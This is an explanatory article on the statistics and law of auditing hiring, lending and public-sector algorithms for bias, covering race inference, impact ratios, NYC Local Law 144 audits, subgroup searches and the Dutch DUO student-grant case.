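
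The alternative is to weight each person by probability, counting a resident of the rich neighbourhood as 0.7 of a person in group A and 0.3 in group B. In this example, weighting gives the correct 40 points, because neighbours have the same chance of approval whatever their group. Weighting fails when neighbours' chances differ by group. Suppose the lender approves 80% of group A and 60% of group B in the rich neighbourhood, and 40% and 20% in the poor one. The true gap is 36 points, but assigning people to groups gives 48 and weighting gives only 19.

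Real data show the same pattern. Chen and colleagues examined about 17 million American mortgage applications that recorded race, and inferred race from location alone for comparison. Assigning people to groups exaggerated the gaps in approval between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and weighting understated them. The size of the error depended on how sure the auditor had to be before assigning someone to a group. A 90% cut-off excluded 63% of applicants from the analysis.

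Assigning people to groups can also shrink the measured gap. Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) prove in *ℓBISG* that it does so within a single area, provided that surnames do not affect outcomes among people of the same race there. If 10% of the people labelled White are Black and 20% of those labelled Black are White, the measured gap is 70% of the true one. Differences between areas can outweigh this shrinkage, as they did in the mortgage data. An auditor who sees only the final figure cannot tell which effect was stronger.

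In North Carolina, the share of voters registered as Democrats was 54.6 points higher among Black voters than among White voters. Both methods put this gap far too low, at 32.5 points for assigning race and 24.1 for weighting. McCartan and colleagues got 48.5 with a correction called BIRDiE, which compares surnames within an area. For example, suppose 90% of people with one surname are Black and 10% of people with another are, and a lender approves 42% of the first group and 58% of the second. If everyone is Black or White and the name itself makes no difference, the approval rates must be 40% for Black applicants and 60% for White ones.

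BIRDiE's assumption fails if the decision-maker reacts to names, which a hiring audit may be designed to detect. Weighting can work in that case, but only if the auditor's model of race includes all the information that the decision system used. That is possible for a simple scoring formula but much harder for a program that reads whole CVs.

Other corrections improve the probabilities themselves. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) uses voter-file data on where each surname is common to correct for the link between surname and address. Chasalow and colleagues replace the census surname table, which most countries lack, with lists of names typical of each group, including lists generated by language models. Combined with BIRDiE, their method estimated gaps nearly as well as standard BISG did. They also found that assigning each Florida voter to the most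 likely race overstated the White share of the electorate by 5.8 points, while averaging the probabilities understated it by 1.4.

An auditor should therefore not rely on a single inferred figure. Reporting the assigned, weighted and corrected gaps together shows how much the conclusion depends on the method. The auditor can also calculate bounds on the gap that hold whatever the races of the unidentified applicants are.

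### Privacy law and protected attributes

An auditor cannot directly compare outcomes by ethnicity or disability unless someone has recorded those traits, and European data protection law restricts the use of such data because misuse can do serious harm. Article 4a of the AI Act allows an exception for bias testing. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which added the article, explains that both providers and deployers can cause bias, and that bias can arise in systems outside the high-risk class, such as tools that score permit applications. In January 2026, while the law was still a proposal, the EU's data protection authorities recommended that such processing be clearly limited and allowed only when strictly necessary, according to the National Law Review.

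An organisation that has to show why synthetic data would not be sufficient can use the results of Zaccour and colleagues as evidence. The duty to delete the sensitive data afterwards protects applicants, but it may prevent a later auditor from checking the original result.

The exception does not require applicants to answer questions about themselves. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), which proposes a way to monitor hiring systems, warns that voluntary answers can bias an audit if members of a minority are less willing to give them. The same could happen if willingness to answer is related to who gets hired.

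### Computing group results without sharing the records

Some techniques let two parties combine their data without showing each other the individual records. *Co-designing for Compliance* uses *secret sharing* between an employer and a trusted third party. In a simplified version, software codes group B as 1 and everyone else as 0, then splits each applicant's code into two random-looking numbers that add up to it, such as 734 and −733. The employer gets one number and the third party gets the other. Each adds up its numbers for the shortlisted applicants, and adding the two totals gives the number of people from group B on the shortlist without either party learning any individual's group.

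This might satisfy the AI Act's rule against giving other parties access to sensitive data, because a single share reveals nothing. But this is not explicit in the Act, so an organisation would be wise to get legal advice first.

LinkedIn uses a related system in production, which Osoba, He and colleagues (2026), in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, describe in detail. Only about 6% of its American members have stated their race, so the company combines their answers with BISG probabilities. One team holds the race data, and the product team holds the scores and outcomes. A test runs as follows:

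1. Both teams encrypt the member IDs, each with its own key. The order of encryption does not affect the result, so they can match records without revealing who the members are.
2. The product team encrypts the outcomes with a method that allows addition and multiplication on the encrypted values.
3. The other team weights each encrypted outcome by the race probabilities and adds up the results for each group.
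4. The product team decrypts only the group results, not the individual race data.

The system repeats the calculation on about 1,000 random resamples to get confidence intervals. It also changes about 5% of members' stated races at random, so that repeated tests cannot reveal anyone's answer with certainty.

Osoba and colleagues report low bias in the two ranking systems they tested, but there is reason for caution. The calculation uses probability weighting, which often understates gaps. LinkedIn also counts a disparity only when the groups' confidence intervals do not overlap, and two 95% intervals can overlap even when the difference between the groups is statistically significant. If both groups' estimates are equally precise, a gap has to be about 40% larger to count as a disparity under LinkedIn's rule than to be significant at the 5% level. In one of the tests, ranking quality for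 every group was below 80% of the figure for the full test data, probably because the audit had to leave out members outside the United States and in certain states.

Both teams work for LinkedIn, so the system protects members' privacy without making the audit independent. An outside auditor could use similar methods or send calculations for the company to run on its own data. Zaccour and colleagues describe an audit of recommendation systems that worked this second way, with the companies returning only noisy totals. Either way, the auditor still needs assurance that the company supplied genuine records, and needs separate checks, such as cryptographic proofs, to confirm that the outputs came from the model actually in use.

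## Comparing outcome rates between groups

The most common automated audit compares how often a program selects people from different groups. It needs only each applicant's job, group and outcome. For each group, the audit software calculates the selection rate and the impact ratio, checks whether the ratio is below 0.8, and tests whether chance could easily explain the gap in selection rates.

The 0.8 threshold, or four-fifths rule, comes from guidelines that American federal agencies issued in 1978. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, has called it "merely a rule of thumb" (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, *Auditing the Audits*, 2025). A ratio below 0.8 can prompt an investigation, but it does not prove that an employer broke the law.

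To test for chance, auditors often use a two-sample z-test. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, use this version:

*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) ÷ √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants, and *p* is the selection rate for both groups combined. A *z* of 1.96 or more is significant at the usual 5% level.

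Suppose a program screens applicants for job X and selects 200 of 400 from group A and 35 of 100 from group B. The rates are 50% and 35%, so the impact ratio is 0.70. The combined rate is 235 ÷ 500 = 0.47, which gives

*z* = 0.15 ÷ √[0.47 × 0.53 × (1/400 + 1/100)] ≈ 2.7.

Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. Job X therefore fails on both counts.

Bommasani and colleagues, following EEOC guidance, count adverse impact only when the ratio is below 0.8 and the gap is significant. Requiring both prevents some false alarms but also misses some real gaps. In the earlier example with 100 applicants in each group and selection rates of 40% and 30%, *z* is only 1.5, so the program passes because there is too little data. If a program selects 5,000 of 10,000 people from one group and 4,500 of 10,000 from another, *z* is about 7 but the ratio is 0.9. The program passes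 again, although 500 more people from the second group would have been selected at the first group's rate. An auditor should report the counts, the ratio and *z* together, so that readers can tell such passes from equal treatment.

### Pooling jobs can hide a gap or create one

Suppose the same employer also uses the program for job Y, where it favours group B slightly.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | B's rate ÷ A's rate |
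|---|---|---|---|
| Job X | 200 of 400 (50%) | 35 of 100 (35%) | 0.70 |
| Job Y | 200 of 400 (50%) | 165 of 300 (55%) | 1.10 |
| Both jobs pooled | 400 of 800 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 1.00 |

The program selected 35 people from group B for job X, but would have selected 50 at group A's rate. For job Y, it selected 15 more people from group B than it would have at group A's rate. These differences cancel, so the pooled audit shows equal selection rates even though applicants from group B were less likely to be selected for job X.

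Pooling jobs can also produce a gap that exists in none of them. Suppose one job takes 60% of applicants from both groups and another takes 20% of both. If 300 people from group A apply for the easier job and 100 for the harder one, and group B does the reverse, the pooled rates are 50% for group A and 30% for group B. The ratio is 0.6, although the program selected both groups at the same rate in each job.

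When an audit covers many small jobs, the auditor can combine them more safely by calculating the shortfall within each job and adding up the shortfalls, as the standard Mantel-Haenszel test does. This removes the false alarm in the last example and can detect a small bias in the same direction across many jobs. But gaps in opposite directions still largely cancel. Compared with each job's overall selection rate, group B is 12 people short in job X and about 9 over in job Y, so the auditor still needs to look at each job separately.

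### Four million applications screened by one vendor

The same thing happened with real applicants. Bommasani and colleagues obtained records from pymetrics, a company that has job applicants play online games and uses the results to recommend some of them to employers. The data cover 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model scored each applicant from 0 to 1. Pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5, and employers were unlikely to consider anyone else.

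The company could ask the researchers to remove confidential information from their paper, but it could not veto the findings.

Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published a similar pooled analysis and found no gap that would prompt scrutiny under American guidelines. Bommasani and colleagues then ran the test on each position separately.

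| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

The last column corrects for multiple testing, because some of the hundreds of tests would show a gap by chance. The researchers use the corrected figures as their main result but note that the uncorrected ones may matter just as much in enforcement, since the EEOC can choose to investigate a single employer.

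The 10.6% is 82 of the 772 positions that had enough data. The researchers left out the other 974 because fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. Dividing 82 by all 1,746 positions would give 4.7%, but that would count the untested positions as passes.

The 82 positions received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, about a quarter of the total. If the models had recommended these applicants at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of the applications would have led to a recommendation. That implies an average gap of about 29 percentage points in these positions, compared with about 6 points between Black and White applicants in the pooled data.

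Pooling positions by occupation did not help much. The ratio for Black applicants fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, where it was 0.65. In computing and mathematical jobs, the ratio was 0.81, just above that threshold, yet 8 of the 48 positions tested showed adverse impact after correction.

About 60% of applicants had no recorded race, partly because each employer decided whether pymetrics could collect demographic data. The researchers did not try to infer race. They expect their figures to understate the total harm, since they could not test positions with too few answers or count affected applicants who gave no race. This is reasonable for the number of people affected, but the 10.6% share could be too high or too low, because employers that allowed collection may differ from those that did not.

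An earlier audit, which pymetrics funded, was more favourable to the company. Wilson and colleagues (2021) inspected seven models and, according to Bommasani and colleagues, found that pymetrics had constrained all seven during training to avoid adverse impact. Both results can be right, because a model can satisfy such a constraint on its training data and still produce a gap among the people who later apply for a particular job. Seven models are also a small sample. If 10.6% of positions have adverse impact against Black applicants, seven positions picked at random would include none of these about 46% of the time.

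Testing each position separately still does not show whether the models keep rejecting the same individuals. Among people who applied to four pymetrics positions, the models rejected 10% from all four. If the decisions had been independent and every position had rejected the average 42% of applicants, about 3% would have been rejected from all four. The researchers also found more repeated rejection than chance would explain when they used a more careful baseline, based on each position's own rejection rate. An audit can detect this only if it follows applicants across employers, which the vendor can do but a single employer cannot.

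### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144 made comparing selection rates a legal duty. Since July 2023, employers in the city have been allowed to use an automated hiring or promotion tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) set out the details in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023).

For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. With the standard American categories, this produces 23 ratios. The auditor must also state how many people it left out of the calculations because their sex or race was unknown. The employer publishes a summary with the counts, rates, ratios and data source, and keeps it online for at least six months after last using the tool.

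The auditor cannot have helped to build, sell or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor also cannot have a job with the employer or vendor, or a financial interest in either.

The rule sets no minimum ratio and requires no significance test. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and still comply with the rule, although other discrimination laws also apply.

*Bias Audit*, a section of the Rules of the City of New York, allows an audit to combine records from several employers. An employer that already uses the tool can rely on such an audit only if it contributed its own records, but the rule sets no minimum contribution. In one of the rule's examples, a vendor supplies data from several employers and the auditor produces one set of tables. Bommasani and colleagues warn that this guidance blurs the distinctions between jobs and between employers.

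The auditor may use test data instead if there are too few real records for a "statistically significant bias audit", a phrase the rule does not define. The summary must then include the reason for using test data and its source.

**Small groups.** The auditor may leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must still publish the group's size and selection rate. A percentage is a poor way to set this limit, because the reliability of an estimate depends on the number of people in the group. An auditor with data on 100,000 people could omit the ratio for a group of 1,900, which is large enough for a reliable estimate. One of the city's examples includes a ratio for a group of four men, because they are 2.4% of a small sample.

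The city's other example shows how unstable ratios for small groups can be. The tool selected 7 of the 17 Native American women, the only group with a ratio below 0.8. Selecting one more would have raised their ratio from 0.79 to 0.90.

Some tools score applicants instead of selecting them. The auditor then calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample. Employers rarely interview exactly the top half, so this method can miss a gap in who gets interviewed. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply, and 50 from each group score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 20, 15 from group A and 5 from group B, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33.

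### What the published audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues collected every Local Law 144 audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit. They counted how often the audits showed possible adverse impact and checked whether readers could rely on the figures.

In 62% of the audits, the job could not be identified, so a reader cannot tell one job's results from another's. Some employers' reports contained the same results as other employers' reports, apparently because they drew on the same analysis. The pooling rule allows this, but a reader often could not tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted the report.

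Three-quarters of the reports were based on records of real applicants and 16% on test data; for the rest, the source was unclear. Some of the test data were worthless. In at least one audit, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. The expected impact ratio in such an audit is close to 1 for every group, however biased the tool is, because the tool has not scored anyone. Another audit used test data that gave every group the same selection rate.

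Auditors often used the 2% exception to leave out ratios for Native Hawaiian, Pacific Islander, American Indian and Alaska Native applicants. Larger samples would help, but pooling data from different jobs to get them brings back the earlier problem.

Despite these weaknesses, 53% of the audits reported at least one ratio below 0.8. An audit with 23 ratios has many chances to produce a low one, especially in small groups, and none of the low ratios came from comparing men and women overall, so the 53% should not be read as the share of tools that were biased. Still, a published audit can contain low ratios, so readers should look at the tables and not just the employer's description of them.

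Auditors also interpreted the formula differently. An impact ratio divides a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, so it cannot exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits included a ratio above 1, usually because the auditor had chosen another group for comparison. One auditor appeared to use the most selected group among those that made up more than 2% of the data. A lower comparison rate raises every group's ratio, so this choice can move a failing ratio above the passing threshold.

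For two of the tools, being selected was bad for the applicant. One of them checked coding tests for plagiarism. When the harmful outcome is rare, an auditor should compare the rates of that outcome as well as the rates of the favourable one. Suppose a plagiarism tool flags 2% of group A and 8% of group B. It flags people in group B four times as often, but if the auditor compares only the rates of not being flagged, 98% and 92%, the ratio is 0.94 and the tool passes easily.

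### Bounds for applicants of unknown race

In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for more than half. Leaving these applicants out is harmless only if, within each group, the tool treated them much like the applicants whose group is known.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing applicants could change a result. If *x* applicants have no recorded group, the selection rate for any one group lies between two extremes:

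selected ÷ (applied + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + *x*) ÷ (applied + *x*)

The group's selection rate is lowest if all the missing applicants belong to it and the program rejected them all, and highest if they all belong to it and the program selected them all. Dividing these two rates by the selection rate of the most selected group gives bounds on the impact ratio.

Suppose another 50 people applied for job X without stating their race. If all of them belonged to group B, its selection rate could be as low as 35 ÷ 150 = 23% if none were selected, or as high as 85 ÷ 150 = 57% if all were selected. With group A's rate still at 50%, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.47 to 1.13. The missing data therefore make it possible that group B was selected at a higher rate than group A, even though the measured ratio of 0.70 looked like a clear failure.

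An auditor can usually narrow these very cautious bounds, because the tool's records should show how many of the 50 applicants it selected. If it selected 20, the worst case for group B is that all 20 belong to group A and the 30 rejected applicants all belong to group B. The selection rates are then 220 ÷ 420 = 52% for group A and 35 ÷ 130 = 27% for group B, a ratio of 0.51. In the best case for group B, the 20 belong to group B and the 30 to group A, and the ratio is 0.99. Group B can no longer have the higher rate, but the audit still cannot rule out nearly equal rates. Local Law 144 does not require auditors to publish the selection rate for people of unknown race. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require this.

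The range narrows further if we assume that the 50 people whose race is missing divide between the groups in the same proportions as everyone else, which puts 10 of them in group B. Group B's rate is then between 35 ÷ 110 and 45 ÷ 110, and the ratio is between 0.64 and 0.82 with group A's rate held at 50%. Most of that range is below 0.8. But the assumption may be wrong, because people who expect discrimination may be less willing to state their race.

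In the published audits, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check had a lower bound below 0.8. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the others. Together, these figures show how many of the reported ratios depend on an assumption about the missing applicants, but they don't estimate how many tools had an adverse impact.

Missing race data affects the results for small groups most. If the program had selected 45 of the 100 people from group B for job X, the ratio would have been 0.9, but 13 applicants of unknown race, out of 513, would be enough to bring the lower bound under 0.8. With as much missing data as pymetrics had, the bounds are so wide that they are almost useless. If 60% of applicants for job X had given no race, group B's selection rate could be anywhere from 4% to 92%.

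### The case for comparing rates

Despite these problems, auditors have good reasons to start with this method. Once an employer has the records, a spreadsheet can do the calculations, and running them for 1,000 jobs takes hardly more work than running them for one. Two auditors with the same table and rules should get the same ratios. Auditors also don't need access to the model or any knowledge of how it makes decisions.

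Above all, comparing outcome rates can find real disparities. Bommasani and colleagues used the same 0.8 threshold that pymetrics had passed on pooled data. Their main change was to apply it to each position separately, and they recommend that regulators and auditors do the same. American guidelines already define adverse impact job by job, so this needs no new legal concept.

Testing each job separately makes the samples smaller. An average pymetrics position received about 2,400 applications. If these matched the overall proportions, about 340 came from people who said they were White and 86 from people who said they were Black. With those numbers, the z-test has less than a 40% chance of detecting a true difference between selection rates of 50% and 40%. An auditor should list the jobs that had too few applicants to test, and not count them as passes. Adding up the shortfalls calculated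 within each job can then show whether the jobs with few applicants tend to favor the same group.

A gap in selection rates also does not show whether the rejected applicants were qualified or whether the employer could have used a less discriminatory method. Bommasani and colleagues could not answer either question for pymetrics, but they could identify the 82 positions where someone should investigate.

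The method's legal basis in the United States is now less secure. On 8 December 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to rescind the selection standards in the 1978 guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* had reported that the proposal was under White House review. TrustList is a minor outlet, so an auditor who relies on the rule should check its status with the EEOC. Employers can still be liable under federal law for practices with an unjustified adverse impact, whatever their intent.

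In a related, better-documented vote on the same day, the EEOC ended the requirement for large companies to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex each year on the EEO-1 form, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). New York's audit rule has its own formula for the impact ratio, so it does not need the federal four-fifths rule. But it defines its race and sex categories as those that employers must report on the EEO-1, so the city may have to rewrite that definition.

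## Searching for affected groups that nobody named in advance

A program can select men and women at the same rate, and Black and White applicants at the same rate, while treating Black women much worse than White women. Suppose 100 people apply from each of four groups:

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| White | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
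| **Total** | 100 of 200 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |

The impact ratio is 1.0 by sex and 1.0 by race, but the program selects Black women and White men at only two-thirds of the rate for White women. The gap disappears in the totals for each sex and each race, just as a gap can disappear when different jobs are pooled.

The idea comes from Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. In their version, a program selects every Black man and every White woman, and nobody else. They found similar problems in models trained on real data by ordinary methods.

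New York's audit rule would catch this example because it requires ratios for combinations of sex and race, but it does not cover age or disability. The number of groups also grows quickly with each added trait. Ten yes/no traits give 20 groups defined by one trait and 180 defined by two. Allowing any number of the ten traits gives 59,048 groups.

### Looking for the largest gap

Software can easily calculate the selection rates of 200 groups. For much larger numbers, Kearns and colleagues turn the search into a prediction problem:

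1. The auditor chooses the protected attributes and the kinds of group to consider.
2. The software trains a simple model to pick out, from those attributes alone, people whom the program rarely selects.
3. It scores this group by multiplying the gap between the group's selection rate and the overall rate by the group's share of all applicants.
4. It adjusts the model to raise the score, and reports the highest-scoring group it finds.

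In the example, Black women score 2.5 (10 points × 25%). If the program rejects everyone in a group that makes up 1% of applicants, that group scores only 0.5 (50 points × 1%). This weighting stops chance results in tiny groups from topping the list, but it can also hide severe harm to a small minority.

Kearns and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions about computing, no fast method can find the worst-treated group in every data set. Ordinary learning methods often work in practice, but a search that finds nothing may have missed an affected group. The search also has to be limited to fairly simple groups. Otherwise it could return the group of everyone the program misjudged, which exists for any imperfect program and gives an auditor nothing to act on.

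Some free tools now run such searches. One of them, *humancompatible.detect* (2025), looks for the subgroup where bias is greatest in a table of data and describes that subgroup in readable terms.

*FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) searches with a decision tree instead. The software checks whether a model's errors vary with any recorded trait, splits people on the trait with the strongest difference, and repeats this within each group until it finds no more significant differences. To check age, it sorts people by age and keeps a running total of how far each person's error is above or below the average. If errors are unrelated to age, the total stays near zero. If the model underrates young people, the total drifts away from zero and then returns, and the turning point shows where to split.

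A tree like this would probably miss the gap in the four-group example. Neither sex nor race shows a gap on its own, so the software would never make the first split. The auditor can avoid this by adding a column that combines sex and race.

### Clustering without protected attributes

Auditors often have no record of race or disability to search by. Clustering groups people by their other characteristics and then looks for groups with unusually bad outcomes. The Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit offers a free clustering tool, which Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, describe and test. It works as follows:

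1. The auditor chooses an outcome to compare, such as wrong decisions or high-risk labels, and sets aside some of the records. Holstege and colleagues set aside 20%.
2. The software puts everyone else in one cluster.
3. It takes the cluster in which the outcome varies most and splits it in two, putting people with similar characteristics together.
4. It keeps the split if both halves are above a minimum size, then looks for another cluster to split.
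5. When no acceptable splits remain, it assigns the set-aside people to the nearest clusters and tests whether each cluster's outcomes differ from everyone else's.

Without the set-aside records, an audit could report a disparity where none exists. Holstege and colleagues ran simulations in which no group was worse off than any other. The clusters still appeared to differ in the data used to form them, but not in new data.

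### Separating real gaps from chance

If an auditor tests 200 groups at the 5% level and the program treats them all equally, about ten will still show a statistically significant gap by chance.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each group's *p-value*, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed, then has to be below 0.05 ÷ 200 = 0.00025. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm to 5% or less, but makes real gaps harder to detect. For example, detecting a difference between selection rates of 50% and 40% now requires about 1,000 people per group instead of 388.

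The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is less strict. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a limit of its rank × 0.05 ÷ 200. Suppose these are the five smallest, and all the others are above their limits:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.00025 | 0.00025 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.00025 | 0.00050 |
| 3 | 0.0008 | 0.00025 | 0.00075 |
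| 4 | 0.0009 | 0.00025 | 0.00100 |
| 5 | 0.0030 | 0.00025 | 0.00125 |

The auditor finds the last p-value that is within its limit, here the fourth, and flags that group and all those ranked above it. This includes the third group, even though its p-value exceeds its own limit. Bonferroni would flag only the first group. Benjamini–Hochberg gives a weaker guarantee: on average, no more than 5% of the flags will be false, provided the tests are independent or positively related. That is usually good enough for a list of groups to investigate further.

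*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) uses Benjamini–Hochberg to flag groups, but that method is not good enough for telling a regulator that a program treats certain groups acceptably. For that, the paper uses a stricter method, which calculates a bound on each group's gap so that all the bounds are correct at once with a chosen probability, say 95%. The software resamples the audit data many times, records the largest error across all the groups each time (after adjusting for group size), and makes the margins wide enough to cover 95% of those errors. An auditor can then pick any group from the list, even the one that looks worst, and quote its bound without further correction.

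The guarantee covers only the groups on the list, and it is exact only in large samples. In simulations with 100 records, all the bounds held simultaneously in 82% to 84% of trials, rather than the intended 90%. With 1,600 records, they did so in 88% to 91% of trials.

Cherian and Candès applied the flagging method to COMPAS, searching combinations of race, sex and age for groups whose false positive rate was at least 5 percentage points above average. They allowed up to 10% of flags to be false. The method flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25. Among Black defendants, the high false positive rates were concentrated in the young. They also found that women with high-risk scores reoffended less often than defendants in general with such scores, so the score overstated women's risk.

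### Tests with planted disparities

Nobody knows which groups a search of real data should find, so researchers plant disparities in data and count how often a tool detects them. Debelak simulated an essay-scoring program with scores from 1 to 4 and compared FairTree with SliceLine, an existing tool that looks for groups with high error. The table shows how often each tool flagged something.

| Planted disparity | FairTree | SliceLine, tuned |
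|---|---|---|
| Boys writing on one topic lose 0.35 points (800 essays) | 100% | 49% |
| A minority of 100 in 500 has a 0.25-point gap | 91% | 3% |
| A minority of 50 in 500 has the same gap | 32% | 5% |
| None (1,000 essays) | 5% | 3% |
| None (100 essays) | 2% | 94% |

With its default settings, SliceLine detected nothing in any of these tests. The tuned version raised false alarms in nearly all the small samples, and the best setting depended on the size of the gap, which an auditor does not know beforehand.

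The FairTree figures are for the better of its two versions, in simulations that its developer designed. The first row is an easier case than the four-group example, because penalising boys on one topic lowers boys' overall average. When Debelak penalised a topic that girls or boys tended to choose, FairTree always flagged something but identified the right cause in only 66% of runs. In the other runs, an auditor could blame the program for treating boys and girls differently when it was penalising the topic.

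Two medical imaging experiments tested searches that had no labels for the affected groups. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), researchers added two artificial features to chest X-rays so that a model's accuracy depended on them. An audit that used information about only one feature missed the larger gaps caused by the other. A search that used no information about either feature separated all four combinations. But the researchers made the features very influential, so the search may do worse on subtler problems.

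Finding that a combination of groups is treated badly also doesn't show whether the combination itself adds to the disadvantage. Suppose being a woman lowers an applicant's chance of selection by 10 points, and belonging to a minority also lowers it by 10. If a minority woman's chance is 20 points lower, fixing the two separate gaps would remove the whole difference. If her chance is 30 points lower, the extra 10 points are an *interaction* and would remain after those gaps were fixed.

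*LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) tested a common rule that reports an interaction whenever a pair of traits has a larger effect than either trait alone. In 150 data sets built with no interactions, the rule with its usual significance test wrongly flagged an average of 66.1 of the 738 pairs in each set. The paper's own method predicts each pair's result by adding the two traits' separate effects, and flags the pair only if the actual result differs from that prediction by more than chance would explain. It wrongly flagged an average of 0.09 pairs per data set. When interactions were planted in the data, the paper's method found 84% of them, compared with 32% for the common rule with an improved significance test.

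Those results are for continuous scores. When the researchers rounded the scores to a questionnaire's few answer options, their method raised at least one false alarm in 20% of data sets, and the published alternatives they tried did so in 73% or more. An auditor of a program that gives ratings from 1 to 5 should expect some false interactions from rounding alone.

### The Dutch student grant checks

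The Dutch education agency DUO pays a grant to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023 it used a simple formula to help decide whose address to check. Students got more points for being young and for living near their parents, and DUO multiplied the points by a factor for their type of education. A 21-year-old living 3 km from their parents started with 65 points. On the lowest-level vocational courses this became 65 × 1.2 = 78, which counted as high risk, while at university it became 65 × 0.8 = 52, which did not. DUO staff then used the scores and written instructions to choose students for home visits.

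According to Algorithm Audit, journalists reported in 2023 that 367 of 376 students whom lawyers were defending in these cases had a migration background. DUO then hired Algorithm Audit to investigate. Holstege and colleagues later described the clustering part of the investigation, which covered 214,599 students from 2014. The tool found three clusters using only the three characteristics in the formula and the resulting risk label.

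| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 56,354 | 123,203 | 35,042 |
| Typical education | University | Higher professional | Vocational |
| Labelled high risk | 3% | 19% | 50% |
| Estimated share with a non-European migration background | 10% | 17% | 41% |

The researchers estimated the last row afterwards, using totals from the national statistics office for each combination of education, age and distance. Data from 2019 gave a similar result. In one cluster, 17% of students had a high-risk label and an estimated 14% had a non-European migration background. In the other, the shares were 46% and 36%.

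This is weaker evidence for the tool than it may seem. The tool formed its clusters from the same characteristics that determined the risk labels, so the clusters were almost bound to differ in their share of high-risk students. Anyone who had read the formula could have predicted that vocational students living near their parents would score high. The tool did produce a short description of the worst-affected students, but only the national statistics showed that many of them had a migration background.

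The statistics also showed a larger disparity in a later step, when staff chose which students to check. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) compares students of non-European background with students of Dutch origin. The formula labelled the first group high risk 2.0 times as often, but staff chose them for home visits 6.2 times as often. Even among students with a high-risk label, staff selected them for checks 5.5 times as often. They were also 3.0 times as likely to get a home visit that found no misuse. The clustering could not have found the staff's contribution, because it compared only the risk labels.

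Algorithm Audit found no sign of prejudice by individual staff, but suggested that instructions such as exempting student houses from visits might have contributed. The data could not show whether misuse was more common in either group. The random checks from 2014 and 2017 were too small to determine this, according to a ministry memo, Hoger Onderwijs en Studiefinanciering's *Nto Brief Vervolgonderzoek CBS en Algorithm Audit naar controle uitwonendenbeurs* (2024).

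The education minister apologised in 2024 for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation. According to Computable, the Dutch data protection authority also found DUO's use of the formula discriminatory and unlawful.

### How a search can mislead

**A cluster may have no social or legal meaning.** It may have a strange description or fail to reappear in new data. DUO's worst-affected cluster had unusually many students aged 15–18 and 25–50, two age ranges that don't form a natural group. Its link to vocational education was clearer, but the government noted in a written answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2024), the lower house of parliament, that type of education is not a protected attribute under the Dutch equal treatment act. The cluster mattered legally because of its link to migration background. Sometimes nobody can explain a cluster. In an X-ray experiment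 for *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025), one cluster matched none of the planted groups and may have reflected a real problem that the researchers did not know about.

Tiny groups are often missing from the results. Holstege and colleagues considered minimum cluster sizes from 5,000 to 30,000 for the 2014 data, so a badly treated group of 2,000 students could not have had its own cluster. Rahul and colleagues skipped 47 combinations of caste and class because each had fewer than 50 cases. When they later tested one such combination, they found an interaction in 12 of 13 language models. An audit report should state the minimum size and list the groups it left out. If a small group is included, its confidence interval will usually be very wide.

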